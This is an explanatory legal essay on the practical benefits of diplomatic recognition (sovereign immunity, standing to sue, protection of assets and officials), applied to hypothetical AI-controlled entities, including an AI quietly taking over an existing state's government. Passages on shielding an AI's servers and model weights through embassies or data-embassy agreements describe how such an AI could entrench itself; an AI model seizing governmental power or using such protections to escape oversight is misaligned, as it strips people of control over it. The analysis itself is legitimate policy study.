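# What diplomatic recognition provides in practice, and which parts an unrecognized AI-controlled entity would need

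## What recognition is, who grants it, and which AI-controlled entities are in question

Diplomatic recognition is one state's acknowledgment that another entity is a state, or that a particular authority represents an existing state. It is a political act with legal consequences. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the US Supreme Court listed the main consequences in American law: a recognized sovereign may sue in US courts, may benefit from immunity when sued, and can expect judges to defer to its acts on its own territory. Regular diplomatic relations also require recognition. Recognition also helps settle who may draw on a state's accounts abroad, who occupies its seat at bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and who can sign treaties in its name.

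An "AI-controlled entity" here means an organization, territory or government in which an AI system actually makes the important decisions, regardless of who signs for it. No government has yet had to decide whether to recognize one. If one appeared, refusing would be an obvious first response, since it takes little effort and no legislation. It is harder to say how much refusal would deny the entity, because foreign ministries control only some of the benefits of recognition. Judges, central banks and the members of international organizations control others and apply their own tests. Unrecognized authorities run by people have also found ways around several of the obstacles that lack of recognition creates.

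### States and governments

*Recognition of states and governments* (Crawford, 2019) distinguishes the state, which is the legal entity, from the government, which is normally its representative. When one state recognizes another, it therefore acknowledges that an entity has become a state. The usual criteria come from the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. When a state recognizes a government, it accepts that a given authority represents an existing state. For example, in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), a dispute over Venezuelan gold in London, the UK Supreme Court had to determine which of two men Britain recognized as president, but nobody doubted that Venezuela was a state.

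When other states decline to treat a territory as a state, there may be a legal vacuum, though Crawford notes that practice reduces its effects in various ways. A state whose government is not recognized keeps title to its property, and the practical problem is who looks after that property in the meantime.

*Recognition of Governments* (2021), published by the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar (SAC-M) six months after that country's coup, explains that governments do not normally seek explicit recognition, because it is usually obvious who controls the institutions of the state. Recognition becomes an issue when rivals claim the same state, as the army and the elected parliamentarians did in Myanmar.

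When it does come up, the traditional test is control. In 1923 William Howard Taft, then US Chief Justice, arbitrated a British claim that rested on concessions from Federico Tinoco's revolutionary regime in Costa Rica. Although Britain had never recognized the regime, Taft held that it had been the government because it had in fact controlled the country. He reasoned that non-recognition by other states was ordinarily good evidence that a regime lacked control, but weaker evidence when those states had objected to how the regime came to power.

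Suppose a dozen states refused to recognize a government because an AI ran it, while conceding that it ran the country effectively. Under Taft's approach, their refusal would give an international tribunal little evidence about whether it was a government. A tribunal might answer that the law has always assumed human rulers, but there is no ruling on this point.

### De jure and de facto, relations and approval

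Older documents, and many American ones, divide recognition of governments into *de jure* ("in law") and *de facto* ("in fact"). In one usage, de jure recognition is full and de facto recognition is provisional, for a regime that has control but may not keep it. Britain recognized the Soviet government de facto in 1921 and de jure in 1924. In another usage, the de jure government is the one that ought to hold power and the de facto government is the one that does, so a state can recognize both at once, as Britain did during the Spanish Civil War. The UK Supreme Court doubted in 2021 that the distinction still has a useful role in British courts, and the Foreign Secretary told the judges that modern British practice is to recognize without either label.

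American lawyers still use "de facto" and "de jure", with a meaning close to the second. Anderson (2025), in *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law*, calls a regime with effective control the de facto government as a matter of international law, and reserves "de jure" for full and formal recognition by another state. An American official who calls a regime the de facto government may therefore be conceding that it runs the country without recognizing it. "Recognition" without either label means formal recognition.

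Establishing diplomatic relations is a further, optional step. Herbert Morrison, the British Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons in 1951 that entering into them was "entirely discretionary", whereas international law set the conditions for recognition. Recognition and diplomatic relations do not always go together. After February 2019 Britain recognized Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela and no longer recognized Nicolás Maduro, but it kept its ambassador in Caracas and Maduro's ambassador stayed in London.

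Officials can talk to an unrecognized authority without recognizing it, because recognition depends on intention. Crawford lists dealings that do not imply recognition: negotiations, unofficial representation, attendance at the same conference, and even joining the same multilateral treaty. Concluding a bilateral treaty or formally opening diplomatic relations usually does imply recognition of a state.

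Lawyers disagree on whether recognition creates a state (the "constitutive" view) or only acknowledges one that already exists (the "declaratory" view). Crawford thinks state practice supports the declaratory view. Under either view, the practical benefits depend on recognition in many places. For example, a judge who must follow the foreign ministry will turn away an unrecognized state even if it is a state under the declaratory view.

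### Who decides

Each state decides for itself whether to recognize another state or government. The United Nations explains on its website that it has no authority to recognize either, because it is neither a state nor a government. It can only admit a state as a member or accept the credentials of a government's representatives. The Security Council can, however, call on all states to withhold recognition, as it did in 1965 and 1966 with the white-minority regime in Rhodesia. Crawford describes a wider duty not to recognize as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of fundamental international rules, such as the seizure of territory.

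*Recognition Rules* (Cole, Hachem and Hathaway, 2025) finds that states' approaches vary so much that different states can recognize different governments of the same country at the same time. It proposes that the UN's Credentials Committee, acting through the General Assembly, should decide for all states. *The Law and Politics of International Recognition* (Beechert, 2025) adds that states also disagree about what recognition means, so its consequences are often unclear. For anyone hoping to isolate an AI-controlled entity, this means that one state's refusal to recognize it binds only that state. Refusals by the UK and the US would still matter more than most, because so many of the world's state assets and commercial disputes end up in London and New York.

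### The United Kingdom

In Britain the executive decides whether to grant recognition, largely under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without needing a statute. Under the one-voice principle, courts must accept the executive's statement on recognition as conclusive. Lord Atkin gave the classic version of the principle in 1939: "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter".

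The principle took more than a century to become settled. In 1828, in the first reported case of its kind, a judge asked the Foreign Office whether Britain had recognized the Federal Republic of Central America, learned that it had not, and disregarded the plaintiff's assertion that it had. Early judges seem to have treated such answers as evidence. By 1894, when a woman tried to sue the Sultan of Johore, the Court of Appeal treated a letter from the Colonial Office as decisive and rebuked an earlier judge for doing his own research. In 2021, Lord Lloyd-Jones, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought the most satisfactory explanation was that recognition is a fact about the British government's own attitude, which only the government can authoritatively report.

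The foreign ministry usually tells the courts whom the country recognizes in a statement called an executive certificate. The statement need not be a formal document. The Supreme Court also accepted what the Foreign Secretary's barrister told it at the hearing. If a statement is ambiguous, the judge should write back to ask what it means, and may not infer the answer from how ministers behave.

A 1924 dispute over Kelantan, on the Malay peninsula, shows most clearly how far British courts defer to their government on whether a state is sovereign. A company wanted to enforce an arbitration award against Kelantan's government, which pleaded that it was sovereign. The Colonial Office certified that Kelantan was an independent state, but enclosed documents that suggested otherwise. Under a 1910 agreement, the ruler could deal politically with foreign powers only through the British King, and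 had to follow a British-appointed adviser's advice in all administration outside religion and Malay custom. The House of Lords held unanimously that the certificate settled the matter. Lord Carson admitted that he would have had great difficulty concluding from the documents alone that Kelantan was independent.

In that case, the English court treated the ruler as sovereign because the minister said he was, even though he had to take a British adviser's advice on nearly everything. If the Foreign Office certified a government whose ministers merely carried out an AI's instructions, the same reasoning would probably prevent a judge from asking who had really made the decisions.

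Certificates about governments are now rare. On 28 April 1980 the Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, announced that Britain would continue to recognize states but would no longer recognize governments. The old practice had caused embarrassment because the public took recognition of a brutal regime as approval. Britain would instead decide how to deal with a new regime based on whether it controlled the territory and seemed likely to keep control. Ministers have made exceptions, including for Libya's National Transitional Council in 2011 and Guaidó in 2019.

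The new policy left judges unsure what to do, because they were supposed to follow the government's position on recognition and the government had stopped stating one. Asked about this in May 1980, another minister, Sir Ian Gilmour, replied that the government's attitude would be "left to be inferred" from its dealings with the regime. Several scholars took this as guidance for the courts, and in 2019 Crawford still wrote that a judge could infer recognition from what the executive does. The Supreme Court has since ruled that judges may not do this, because guessing at ministers' intentions would intrude on a decision that the constitution gives to ministers.

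Where there is no certificate, a British judge decides whether the body is in fact the government. This approach comes from a case about Somalia in the early 1990s, after the state there had collapsed. The judge considers whether the body is the constitutional government, how much administrative control it has and how stable that control is, the British government's dealings with it, and, in marginal cases, the attitude of other states. The dealings count only as part of the evidence on whether the body governs.

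In Britain, if ministers don't say whether they recognize a government, the judge decides its status on the facts, which could favor an AI that administers a country competently. To keep an AI-controlled government out of the courts, ministers would have to say expressly that they do not recognize it.

### The United States

In the United States, only the President can decide whether to recognize a foreign sovereign. The Supreme Court held this in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*. A 2002 law let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" entered in their passports as their place of birth. The State Department refused to do this for Menachem Zivotofsky, born there that year, because no president had then recognized any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court sided with the State Department. It reasoned that the Constitution directs the President to receive ambassadors, and that scholars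 at the founding thought receiving an ambassador amounted to recognizing the sovereign who sent him. It also reasoned that only the President can negotiate treaties or open diplomatic relations, and that foreign governments need a single clear answer on whether the United States recognizes them. Congress therefore may not recognize a foreign sovereign itself or force the President to contradict his own position in an official document.

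The Court kept the holding narrow. Congress still controls trade and embassy funding, and treaties and ambassadors need the Senate's consent. The majority conceded that without these, recognition "may seem a hollow act". Anderson points out that the judgment leaves open whether the President's exclusive power extends to the legal consequences of recognition, such as immunity, access to courts and control of state property. Congress has supplied those consequences itself at least once. After President Carter withdrew recognition from the government in Taiwan, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 required American courts and agencies to keep applying US law to Taiwan as before. A president's refusal to recognize an AI-controlled entity would settle its formal status in Washington, but not necessarily its treatment under American law.

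American courts also ask the executive whom it recognizes. In March 2026, a federal court in New York asked who legally represented Venezuela. The government replied with a "statement of interest" that relied on a State Department letter (MercoPress, 2026). According to the letter, which ArcaMax quotes, the United States was recognizing acting president Delcy Rodríguez as the "sole Head of State, able to take action on behalf of Venezuela." The letter serves the same purpose as a British executive certificate.

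The events around the letter show that recognition can involve many separate decisions. Washington had announced the return of diplomatic relations the week before the letter. It lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez personally only on 1 April, according to the Associated Press' *US lifts sanctions on Venezuela's acting President Delcy Rodriguez* (2026). On 20 July the Justice Department relied on the March recognition when it asked a court to dismiss claims against Rodríguez, as PolitiFact's *Why the Trump administration wants to grant immunity to Venezuelan acting president* describes. In September, when Rodríguez was to meet President Trump, a State Department spokeswoman insisted in an interview carried by La Verdad's *EE. UU. descarta que reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez legitime al gobierno* (2026) that the meeting was not meant to confer legitimacy on an unelected leader.

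### Three kinds of AI-controlled entity

Recognition would matter very differently to different AI-controlled entities, so it helps to fix three kinds and give them letters. All three are hypothetical.

Kind A is an enterprise without territory in which an AI makes the important decisions. It may be a company, a foundation, or a looser collection of accounts and contracts. Because it has no land or population, it is not a candidate for statehood, and foreign ministries would have nothing to recognize. It needs legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties under a given legal system. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), most legal systems could grant legal personality to an AI, but none is required to.

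Kind B is a new breakaway territory that an AI administers. It has people and land, and it seeks recognition as a state. Most people probably picture this kind of entity when they think of refusing to recognize an AI. It is also the easiest to refuse, because foreign governments need only do nothing, and the state it broke away from would press them to keep refusing. Foreign governments might also have legal grounds to refuse. If the territory was seized by unlawful force, the duty of non-recognition could apply. If the AI ran on computers that a foreign power controlled, they could deny that the territory was independent.

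Kind C is an existing state whose government an AI has come to control. The cabinet may openly hand its decisions to the AI, or ministers may have drifted into signing whatever it recommends, without outsiders being able to tell. The state keeps its flag, its constitution, its UN seat and the recognition that other states gave it long ago. If the AI gained its influence through officials who took office lawfully, there has been no coup to prompt a review, and the United Nations notes that a normal change of government raises no issue over credentials.

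For kind C, withholding recognition means withdrawing it, which is harder. Foreign governments would first have to establish that the AI was in control, then decide who represented the state instead. Britain had a rival authority to turn to in Libya and Venezuela, but a country that had gradually come under an AI's control might not have one. Without a rival authority, the state would still own its embassies and reserves, but nobody abroad would have clear authority to manage them.

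### What to ask of each benefit

Judging what an entity would lose means taking the benefits one at a time and asking the same questions of each:

1. What does the benefit do for the entity that has it?
2. Who grants it: a foreign ministry, a court, a bank, the members of an organization?
3. By what test do they grant it, and does that test turn on recognition?
4. What substitute is there, meaning an arrangement that gives an unrecognized entity the same function?
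5. Who can withdraw the substitute, and how easily?

Diplomatic relations are a simple first example. They give a government an official channel to another government, and staff abroad whose status the host accepts. The host's foreign ministry grants them at its discretion, normally only to a state and government that it recognizes. Britain recognized Guaidó but did not establish diplomatic relations with him, and it refused diplomatic status to Vanessa Neumann, his representative in London. Neumann still had contacts with British ministers, including the Prime Minister, which gave her much of the access that an embassy would have provided. But these contacts gave her no formal status, and ministers could have ended them by refusing to meet her again.

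## Immunity from lawsuits, prosecution and seizure

Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a state in another state's courts. Immunity from execution is a separate protection, which stops a creditor who has won a judgment from seizing the state's property to collect the debt. Courts once treated a foreign state's immunity as nearly absolute. As governments went into business, running shipping lines and issuing bonds, most countries narrowed the rule to cover sovereign acts but not commercial ones.

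American judges used to rely heavily on the State Department to tell them when a foreign state was immune. In 1976 Congress passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), which gives judges rules to apply themselves. The UN General Assembly adopted similar rules in 2004 in the Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property. By 2025 the convention still lacked the thirty ratifications it needs to enter into force, but judges often cite parts of it as evidence of customary international law. Under either text, a judge first decides whether the defendant is a state, then whether the act was sovereign or commercial and whether another exception applies. Whether the state's property can then be seized is a separate decision.

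### Is the defendant a state?

Under the FSIA, a "foreign state" includes the state's political subdivisions and its "agencies or instrumentalities". An agency is a separate legal person, such as a company, that is an organ of the state or is majority-owned by it. The state must own the shares directly, so in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) the US Supreme Court denied this status to two chemical companies that Israel had owned only through other companies. The UN Convention is stricter. It counts agencies as the state only when they are entitled to exercise sovereign authority and are actually doing so.

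A private company or foundation run by an AI (kind A) would not normally qualify for immunity, however much power it had. It could gain immunity by becoming part of a state, for example if a government bought most of its shares.

Whether a breakaway territory (kind B) has immunity could depend on recognition. In Britain it does, because the State Immunity Act 1978 makes the Foreign Secretary's certificate conclusive on whether a territory is a state. The UN Convention's definitions do not mention recognition. Neither do the FSIA's, so American judges have had to find their own test.

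Some older decisions gave unrecognized authorities immunity. In *Wulfsohn v. Russian Socialist Federated Soviet Republic* (1923), the owners of furs that the Soviet authorities had confiscated sued Soviet Russia in New York. The United States did not recognize the Soviet government, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that a government in control of its territory exists in fact even if it is unrecognized, and that American courts could not try it without its consent.

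The House of Lords granted immunity to a de facto authority in *The Arantzazu Mendi* (1939). During the Spanish Civil War, the Republican government sued in London for possession of a Spanish ship that Franco's Nationalists had requisitioned. The Foreign Office told the court that Britain recognized the Republic as the only de jure government of Spain, but also recognized that the Nationalists had de facto administrative control over most of the country. On that basis, the Lords ruled against the Republic. Because the Nationalists had this limited recognition, the case offers little help to an authority that Britain refuses to recognize at all.

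### The PLO and Taiwan

The leading cases under the FSIA concern the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In 1985 hijackers seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and killed an American passenger, Leon Klinghoffer. When his family sued, the PLO argued that it was a state and therefore immune. In *Klinghoffer v. SNC Achille Lauro* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York applied essentially the Montevideo criteria and rejected the argument because the PLO had no defined territory or permanent population under its control. The court added that an unrecognized regime can be sued even where it could not bring a claim itself.

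The Palestinian side had a somewhat better case in *Ungar v. PLO* (2005), because by then the Palestinian Authority administered parts of the West Bank and Gaza. The relatives of Yaron Ungar, an American whom Hamas gunmen had killed in Israel in 1996, had won a default judgment of about $116 million, and the appeals court in Boston upheld it. The court found that the Authority did not meet the criteria for a state, because under the Oslo accords it had only limited powers of government and could not conduct foreign relations.

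Both courts decided on the facts rather than relying only on Washington's never having recognized Palestine. An AI-run territory with settled borders, a population and no outside control could therefore argue that it passes the test the PLO failed. That argument might fail, because in 2016 the New York appeals court treated the executive's refusal to recognize Palestine as conclusive on whether the PLO was sovereign, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* makes it easier for a judge to do the same.

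The 2016 ruling also showed that lack of recognition can sometimes help a defendant. A jury had awarded American victims of attacks in Israel damages that came to $655.5 million after trebling. The appeals court threw out the award for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. The attacks had taken place abroad, and the PLO had too little connection with the United States. The PLO could object on this ground because it was not a state, whereas the same court had held in 2009 that foreign states have no constitutional right to do so.

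Congress responded in 2019 with a law that named the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. If they paid the families of attackers who had killed or injured Americans, or carried on certain activities in the United States, the law would treat them as having consented to suits by American terrorism victims. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. The Court reasoned that the Constitution limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less tightly than that of state courts, and that Congress had tied jurisdiction to conduct that involved the United States and raised sensitive questions of foreign policy. Although *Fuld* did not concern immunity, it suggests that an AI-controlled entity without immunity could not rely on keeping its operations out of the United States to avoid being sued there. Congress could probably write a similar law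 for it, provided that the law rested on some comparable link to American interests.

Taiwan has the same immunity in American courts as a recognized state, with the same exceptions, because the Taiwan Relations Act extends American laws about foreign states to it. In *Millen Industries v. Coordination Council for North American Affairs* (1988), the appeals court in Washington treated Taiwan's unofficial office in the United States as part of a foreign state under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA). In *Liu v. Republic of China* (1989), the widow of Henry Liu, a journalist murdered in California, could sue Taiwan under one of these exceptions because the head of its military intelligence had ordered the killing.

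The Taiwan Relations Act fully substitutes for recognition in American immunity law. Only Congress can repeal it, so the President cannot withdraw its protection alone. But Congress passed it to preserve an existing relationship with a friendly government, and an AI-run territory would have to build that kind of support from nothing.

### Commercial acts and other exceptions

Once a defendant counts as a state, the claimant has to show that an exception to immunity applies. The most important exception covers commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Under the FSIA, judges must consider the nature of an act and ignore its purpose. When Argentina issued bonds to stabilize its currency and then postponed payment, the Supreme Court held in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) that it had acted like any private borrower. A year later, in *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson*,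 the Court held that an American who said Saudi police had tortured him could not sue, because policing is a sovereign activity even when it results from a dispute at a state hospital. Under the UN Convention, a judge may also consider an act's purpose in some circumstances.

On this approach, it would not matter whether an AI or a minister had made the decision. An AI-run government (kind C) that sold computing services to foreign customers and broke the contracts would have no immunity from their claims, but it would probably be immune from a claim over a customer's arrest that the AI had ordered.

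A state can also waive immunity, as borrowers routinely do in bond contracts, or lose it by agreeing to arbitrate. Other exceptions cover certain injuries inside the United States and certain expropriations. Under another exception, American victims can sue a country for torture, hostage-taking and killings committed abroad if the State Department has designated it a state sponsor of terrorism. Iran has faced many such suits, although the United States still recognizes it as a state. A government worried about an AI-controlled state could therefore expose it to some lawsuits without withdrawing recognition, but only if the state's conduct fitted the terrorism laws.

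### Seizing property

Even after winning a lawsuit against a state, a creditor can generally seize the state's property under the FSIA only if it is in the United States, the state uses it for a commercial activity there, and a further condition is met. For example, the state may have waived its immunity, or the property may be connected to the claim. The rules are looser for the property of a state's agencies that do business in the United States.

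In *Rubin v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), survivors of a bombing in Jerusalem held a $71.5 million judgment against Iran and tried to collect it by taking ancient Persian artifacts on loan to the University of Chicago. Iran had already lost its immunity from the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court held that the artifacts kept their separate immunity from seizure.

The UN Convention has a comparable rule and lists property that courts should presume to be non-commercial: embassy bank accounts, military property, central-bank property, cultural heritage and state archives. Many countries have special rules for central-bank reserves, and creditors fought over Afghanistan's reserves in *Havlish v. Taliban*.

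Governments sometimes protect assets from seizure by order. On 9 January 2026, six days after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, President Trump declared a national emergency and shielded certain Venezuelan oil revenues in US Treasury accounts from creditors, according to Courthouse News. The United States did not recognize Delcy Rodríguez's government until March. A US president can therefore protect a country's money from creditors before recognizing its government, but the money stays under American control.

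### Heads of state and other officials

The people who lead a state need a different kind of immunity. Sitting heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have personal immunity from lawsuits and prosecution, whatever the accusation, until they leave office. Lower officials and former leaders have immunity only for their official acts. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* explains, the FSIA governs neither kind. The Supreme Court held in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) that the Act does not cover individual officials, and in *Halkbank* (2023) that it does not apply to criminal cases. Judge-made law governs both questions, which leaves the executive more influence. *Halkbank* concerned a Turkish state-owned bank charged in the United States with helping Iran evade sanctions, so a state company run by an AI could not use the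 FSIA to avoid prosecution either.

Recognition decided whether Manuel Noriega had immunity from US prosecution. Noriega was the general who ruled Panama until US forces invaded in December 1989 and seized him. Charged in Florida with drug trafficking, he claimed immunity as Panama's de facto ruler. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States' Prosecution of Nicolás Maduro Moros* (2026), the trial judge rejected the claim because neither Panama's constitution nor the United States had ever recognized him as head of state. The appeals court agreed, deferring to the executive branch.

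Unlike Noriega, who had control without recognition and went to prison, Haiti's elected president Jean-Bertrand Aristide was still recognized after he lost power in a coup. He was living in exile when a Haitian widow sued him in New York over her husband's death. In *Lafontant v. Aristide* (1994), the court sought the government's view and the State Department replied with a "suggestion of immunity", as EJIL: Talk!'s *Which Immunity for Nicolás Maduro?* recounts. The court found him immune and dismissed the case.

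Maduro's prosecution raises the issue again. Two days after his capture, he appeared in a Manhattan court on narco-terrorism, cocaine and weapons charges and told the judge, "I am still president." Just Security's *Head of State Immunity and Maduro on Trial* opens its account of the law with that remark. By early December 2026, no judge had ruled on whether he is immune.

Maduro's lawyers formally claimed immunity in September. They relied on the *Arrest Warrant* case, according to JURIST's *Former Venezuelan president Maduro and wife move to dismiss drug trafficking indictment* (2026). In that case, the International Court of Justice held in 2002 that Belgium had violated international law by issuing a warrant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's sitting foreign minister. Europa Press' *EEUU desestima la inmunidad de Maduro porque no lo considera presidente* (2026) reported in October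 that the State Department had answered that Maduro was not Venezuela's head of state. Prosecutors then added a charge of conspiracy to commit torture. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who was overseeing the case, died later that month, according to ABC News' *Federal Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who oversaw Nicolas Maduro case, has died* (2026), and the case passed to Judge Analisa Torres.

*Jueza de Nueva York evaluará inmunidad de Maduro el 17 de diciembre*, in the pro-Maduro newspaper CiudadCCS, describes a fuller argument that the defense filed in November. Maduro's lawyers want the court to decide whether he had immunity at the moment of his arrest, and they say prosecutors accept that he exercised presidential powers after 2019. They note that the UN General Assembly kept accepting his government's credentials, with only five states opposed in December 2025, and that Trump spoke to him by telephone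 late that year. They also argue that it is illogical for Washington to recognize Rodríguez, whom Maduro appointed as vice president after an election that Washington rejected.

Prosecutors replied on 30 November, according to Prado (2026) in *Fiscalía de NY usa silencio del "Rodrigato" para pedir que se rechace*. They argue that only the President can grant recognition, and Washington has not recognized Maduro since January 2019. They add that trafficking and torture are not official acts, and that Rodríguez's government has never asked Washington to give Maduro immunity. Judge Torres will hear the arguments on 17 December. If she rejects the immunity claims, the trial should begin on 14 June 2027, according to the reporter Olivia Torres (2026) in *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores' Immunity*.

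Maduro will probably lose on personal immunity, although the Noriega rulings come from another federal circuit and do not bind the court in New York. Transnational Litigation Blog calls it "inconceivable" that an American court would second-guess the President about who was Venezuela's head of state. The point is less settled abroad. In a 2025 case about Bashar al-Assad of Syria, France's highest court for criminal cases reasoned that personal immunity cannot depend on recognition by the prosecuting state, because any government could then authorize prosecution of a foreign leader by ceasing to recognize him. Völkerrechtsblog's *Head of State Immunity* (2026) suggests that American practice either disproves the supposed customary rule of absolute immunity or is eroding it.

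Rodríguez's case shows how recognition can help an official who is sued. Three Americans whom Venezuela had imprisoned sued her and other officials in Florida, alleging torture. On 14 July 2026 the judge approved $314 million in damages, but the award did not cover Rodríguez, PolitiFact reports. Six days later, the Justice Department cited her recognition in asking the court to dismiss the claims against her, without disputing the allegations.

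Immunity for official acts can also depend on having a recognized government to claim it. After the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling, Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former prime minister of Somalia living in Virginia, argued in the lower courts for immunity under judge-made law. The State Department opposed him, partly because the United States then recognized no Somali government that could request immunity for him, and he lost.

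### What immunity would protect for an AI-controlled entity

The computers an AI depends on could be its most valuable property abroad. If the entity is a recognized state, the protection of its servers would depend on their use. Servers that run its tax system would probably be immune from seizure, while servers it rents to customers would not. Many servers would serve both government and commercial purposes. In *Alcom v. Republic of Colombia* (1984), the House of Lords considered an embassy bank account used for many kinds of expenses, and held that creditors could not seize it unless Colombia had set it aside solely for commercial transactions. A British court might treat a mixed-use server the same way.

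Stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are harder to classify. A state might claim them as part of its archives, which the UN Convention protects if they are not for sale. They would be safest inside an embassy, which the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 bars the host from searching. That convention also makes a mission's archives inviolable wherever they are. Weights on a cloud company's computers would be more exposed, because a court could direct its order to the company, which has no immunity. Immunity also does not prevent someone from stealing a copy.

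States can also agree to protect computers that are not in an embassy. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep backups of essential records, such as its population, land and business registers, in a data center there in case of invasion or cyberattack. The premises of this "data embassy" are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and the equipment is exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution. This is close to the protection an AI would want for its own servers, but Luxembourg gave it to a fellow member of the European Union whose purposes it knew.

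Other countries have since adopted versions of the idea. Monaco signed its own agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain instead passed a cloud computing law in 2018 that applies the law of foreign customers' home countries to the data they store in its data centers. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three levels of protection. The highest would let a foreign government run its own data center in the kingdom under a bilateral agreement. The lowest would let an ordinary provider host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

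An existing state under an AI's control (kind C) could seek such an agreement like any other state, and its partner might not know that an AI was in charge. A breakaway territory would have more trouble, because concluding a bilateral treaty usually implies recognition, though it would need only one willing host. An AI-run company could use a law like Bahrain's without any treaty, but that law only changes which country's rules apply to the data. In each case the host could later repeal its law or break its promise, and it would physically hold the machines.

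Warships have strong protection, as do ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. In 2012 a court in Ghana detained the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, at the request of a fund that held defaulted Argentine bonds. Argentina went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered the ship's release about ten weeks after it was detained. A cargo ship carrying computer equipment for sale would have no such immunity, even if a state owned it. A ship flying only the flag of an unrecognized territory would have even less protection, because other countries might treat it as stateless, and their navies may board stateless ships on the high seas.

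Withholding recognition would probably have its greatest effect on human officials, because a court can imprison the president who signs an AI's decrees or the envoy who negotiates for it, but not the AI itself. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, considered in a 2022 report that personal immunity belongs to whoever actually holds the office of head of state, however they obtained it, as Transnational Litigation Blog notes. A president who took every instruction from an AI would therefore still have immunity, but the AI would not, because it holds no office. If the United States stopped recognizing that president, American prosecutors could prosecute him much as they have Maduro. The staff of an AI-run company would have no official immunity to begin with, and those of an unrecognized territory would risk arrest or a lawsuit whenever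 they traveled to a country that did not accept their status.

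## Suing in foreign courts and having its laws given effect

To recover a debt through a foreign court, a government needs standing, the right to bring a claim there. Courts may refuse to hear claims by an unrecognized government or by companies it owns. They may also refuse to give effect to its laws, registrations and expropriations, and that refusal can decide a dispute between private parties over who owns a cargo or whether a couple is still married.

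An unrecognized authority can be immune from suit in a foreign court and still be unable to sue there. In 1923, New York's highest court held Soviet Russia immune in *Wulfsohn* but refused to let it sue a man named Cibrario, whom the Soviet government accused of misappropriating its money in a New York bank. Thormodsgard and Moore, in *Recognition in International Law*, thought the second ruling went too far. They agreed that a court should turn away an unrecognized government that claims its predecessor's property, because the judge would have to choose between political rivals. They saw no such reason when the government claimed its own money.

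### Suing in the United States

The US Supreme Court set out the American rule in *Guaranty Trust Co. v. United States* (1938). A state's legal rights belong to the state, but only the government the executive recognizes may sue to enforce them. In July 1917 an official of Russia's Provisional Government deposited $5 million with the Guaranty Trust Company in New York. The Bolsheviks overthrew that government in November, and the bank later said it had kept the balance to offset its own losses in Russia. The United States recognized the Soviet government only in 1933, then took over Soviet claims against Americans and sued the bank. The bank replied that New York's six-year time limit for suing had expired.

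The Supreme Court rejected the US government's argument that the limitation period could not have run while American courts were closed to the Soviet government. The United States had continued to recognize the Provisional Government's envoys, so Russia had always had someone who could sue. One of them, Serge Ughet, sued a railroad and collected about $1 million on behalf of a government that no longer existed. Over $700,000 of that went to the US Treasury as interest on the Provisional Government's debts.

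This is the main danger of losing recognition for an existing state under an AI's control (kind C). If the US government recognized an exiled rival instead, the rival could collect the state's debts in American courts, and the time limit could expire on claims that the AI-run government could not bring. A breakaway territory (kind B) might have no recognized rival to sue on its behalf. It could then argue that the time limit should be suspended, because New York courts have not counted time against a plaintiff that had no court in which to sue.

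A recognized government can sue much as a private company can. In *Pfizer Inc. v. India* (1978), the Supreme Court let foreign governments claim triple damages from drug companies under American antitrust law. The Court added that only governments "recognized by the United States and at peace with us" may use American courts, and that the executive alone decides which governments qualify. South Vietnam had also joined the litigation but lost its claim after surrendering to a government that the United States did not recognize.

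Hostile relations alone do not bar a foreign government from suing in U.S. courts. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), a Cuban state bank sued over the proceeds of a sugar shipment after the United States had broken off diplomatic relations with Cuba. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because the United States still recognized Cuba and was not at war with it, regardless of whether Cuban courts would have treated an American plaintiff equally well. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged criticism of the rule that unrecognized governments cannot sue and left open whether one ever could.

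### Permission from the State Department

Lower courts have since let unrecognized governments sue when the executive is willing. *Liberia v. Bickford* (Field, 1994) traces this practice through three cases.

In *Transportes Aereos de Angola v. Ronair* (1982), Angola's state airline, which was separately incorporated, sued an American company in Delaware. The United States had not recognized the government in Luanda or, according to Field, Angola as a state. But the Commerce Department had licensed the contract, and the judge thought the license could itself amount to a grant of standing. The State Department had also written that the lawsuit "would be consistent with the foreign policy interests of the United States".

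The second case involved Iran, which the United States recognized as a state without recognizing its government. The state-owned National Petrochemical Company sued foreign traders in New York over a failed purchase of chemicals. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the United States did not recognize Ayatollah Khomeini's government, but the appeals court reinstated it in 1988. According to the case note *National Petrochemical Co. of Iran v. the M/T Stolt Sheaf* (1989), the test was whether the executive branch had shown it was willing to let the plaintiff sue. The judges pointed to the agreement that had ended the hostage crisis, the tribunal in The Hague still hearing claims between the two countries, and a 1955 treaty that neither country had terminated. They also had a brief in which the US government supported Iran's access to the court.

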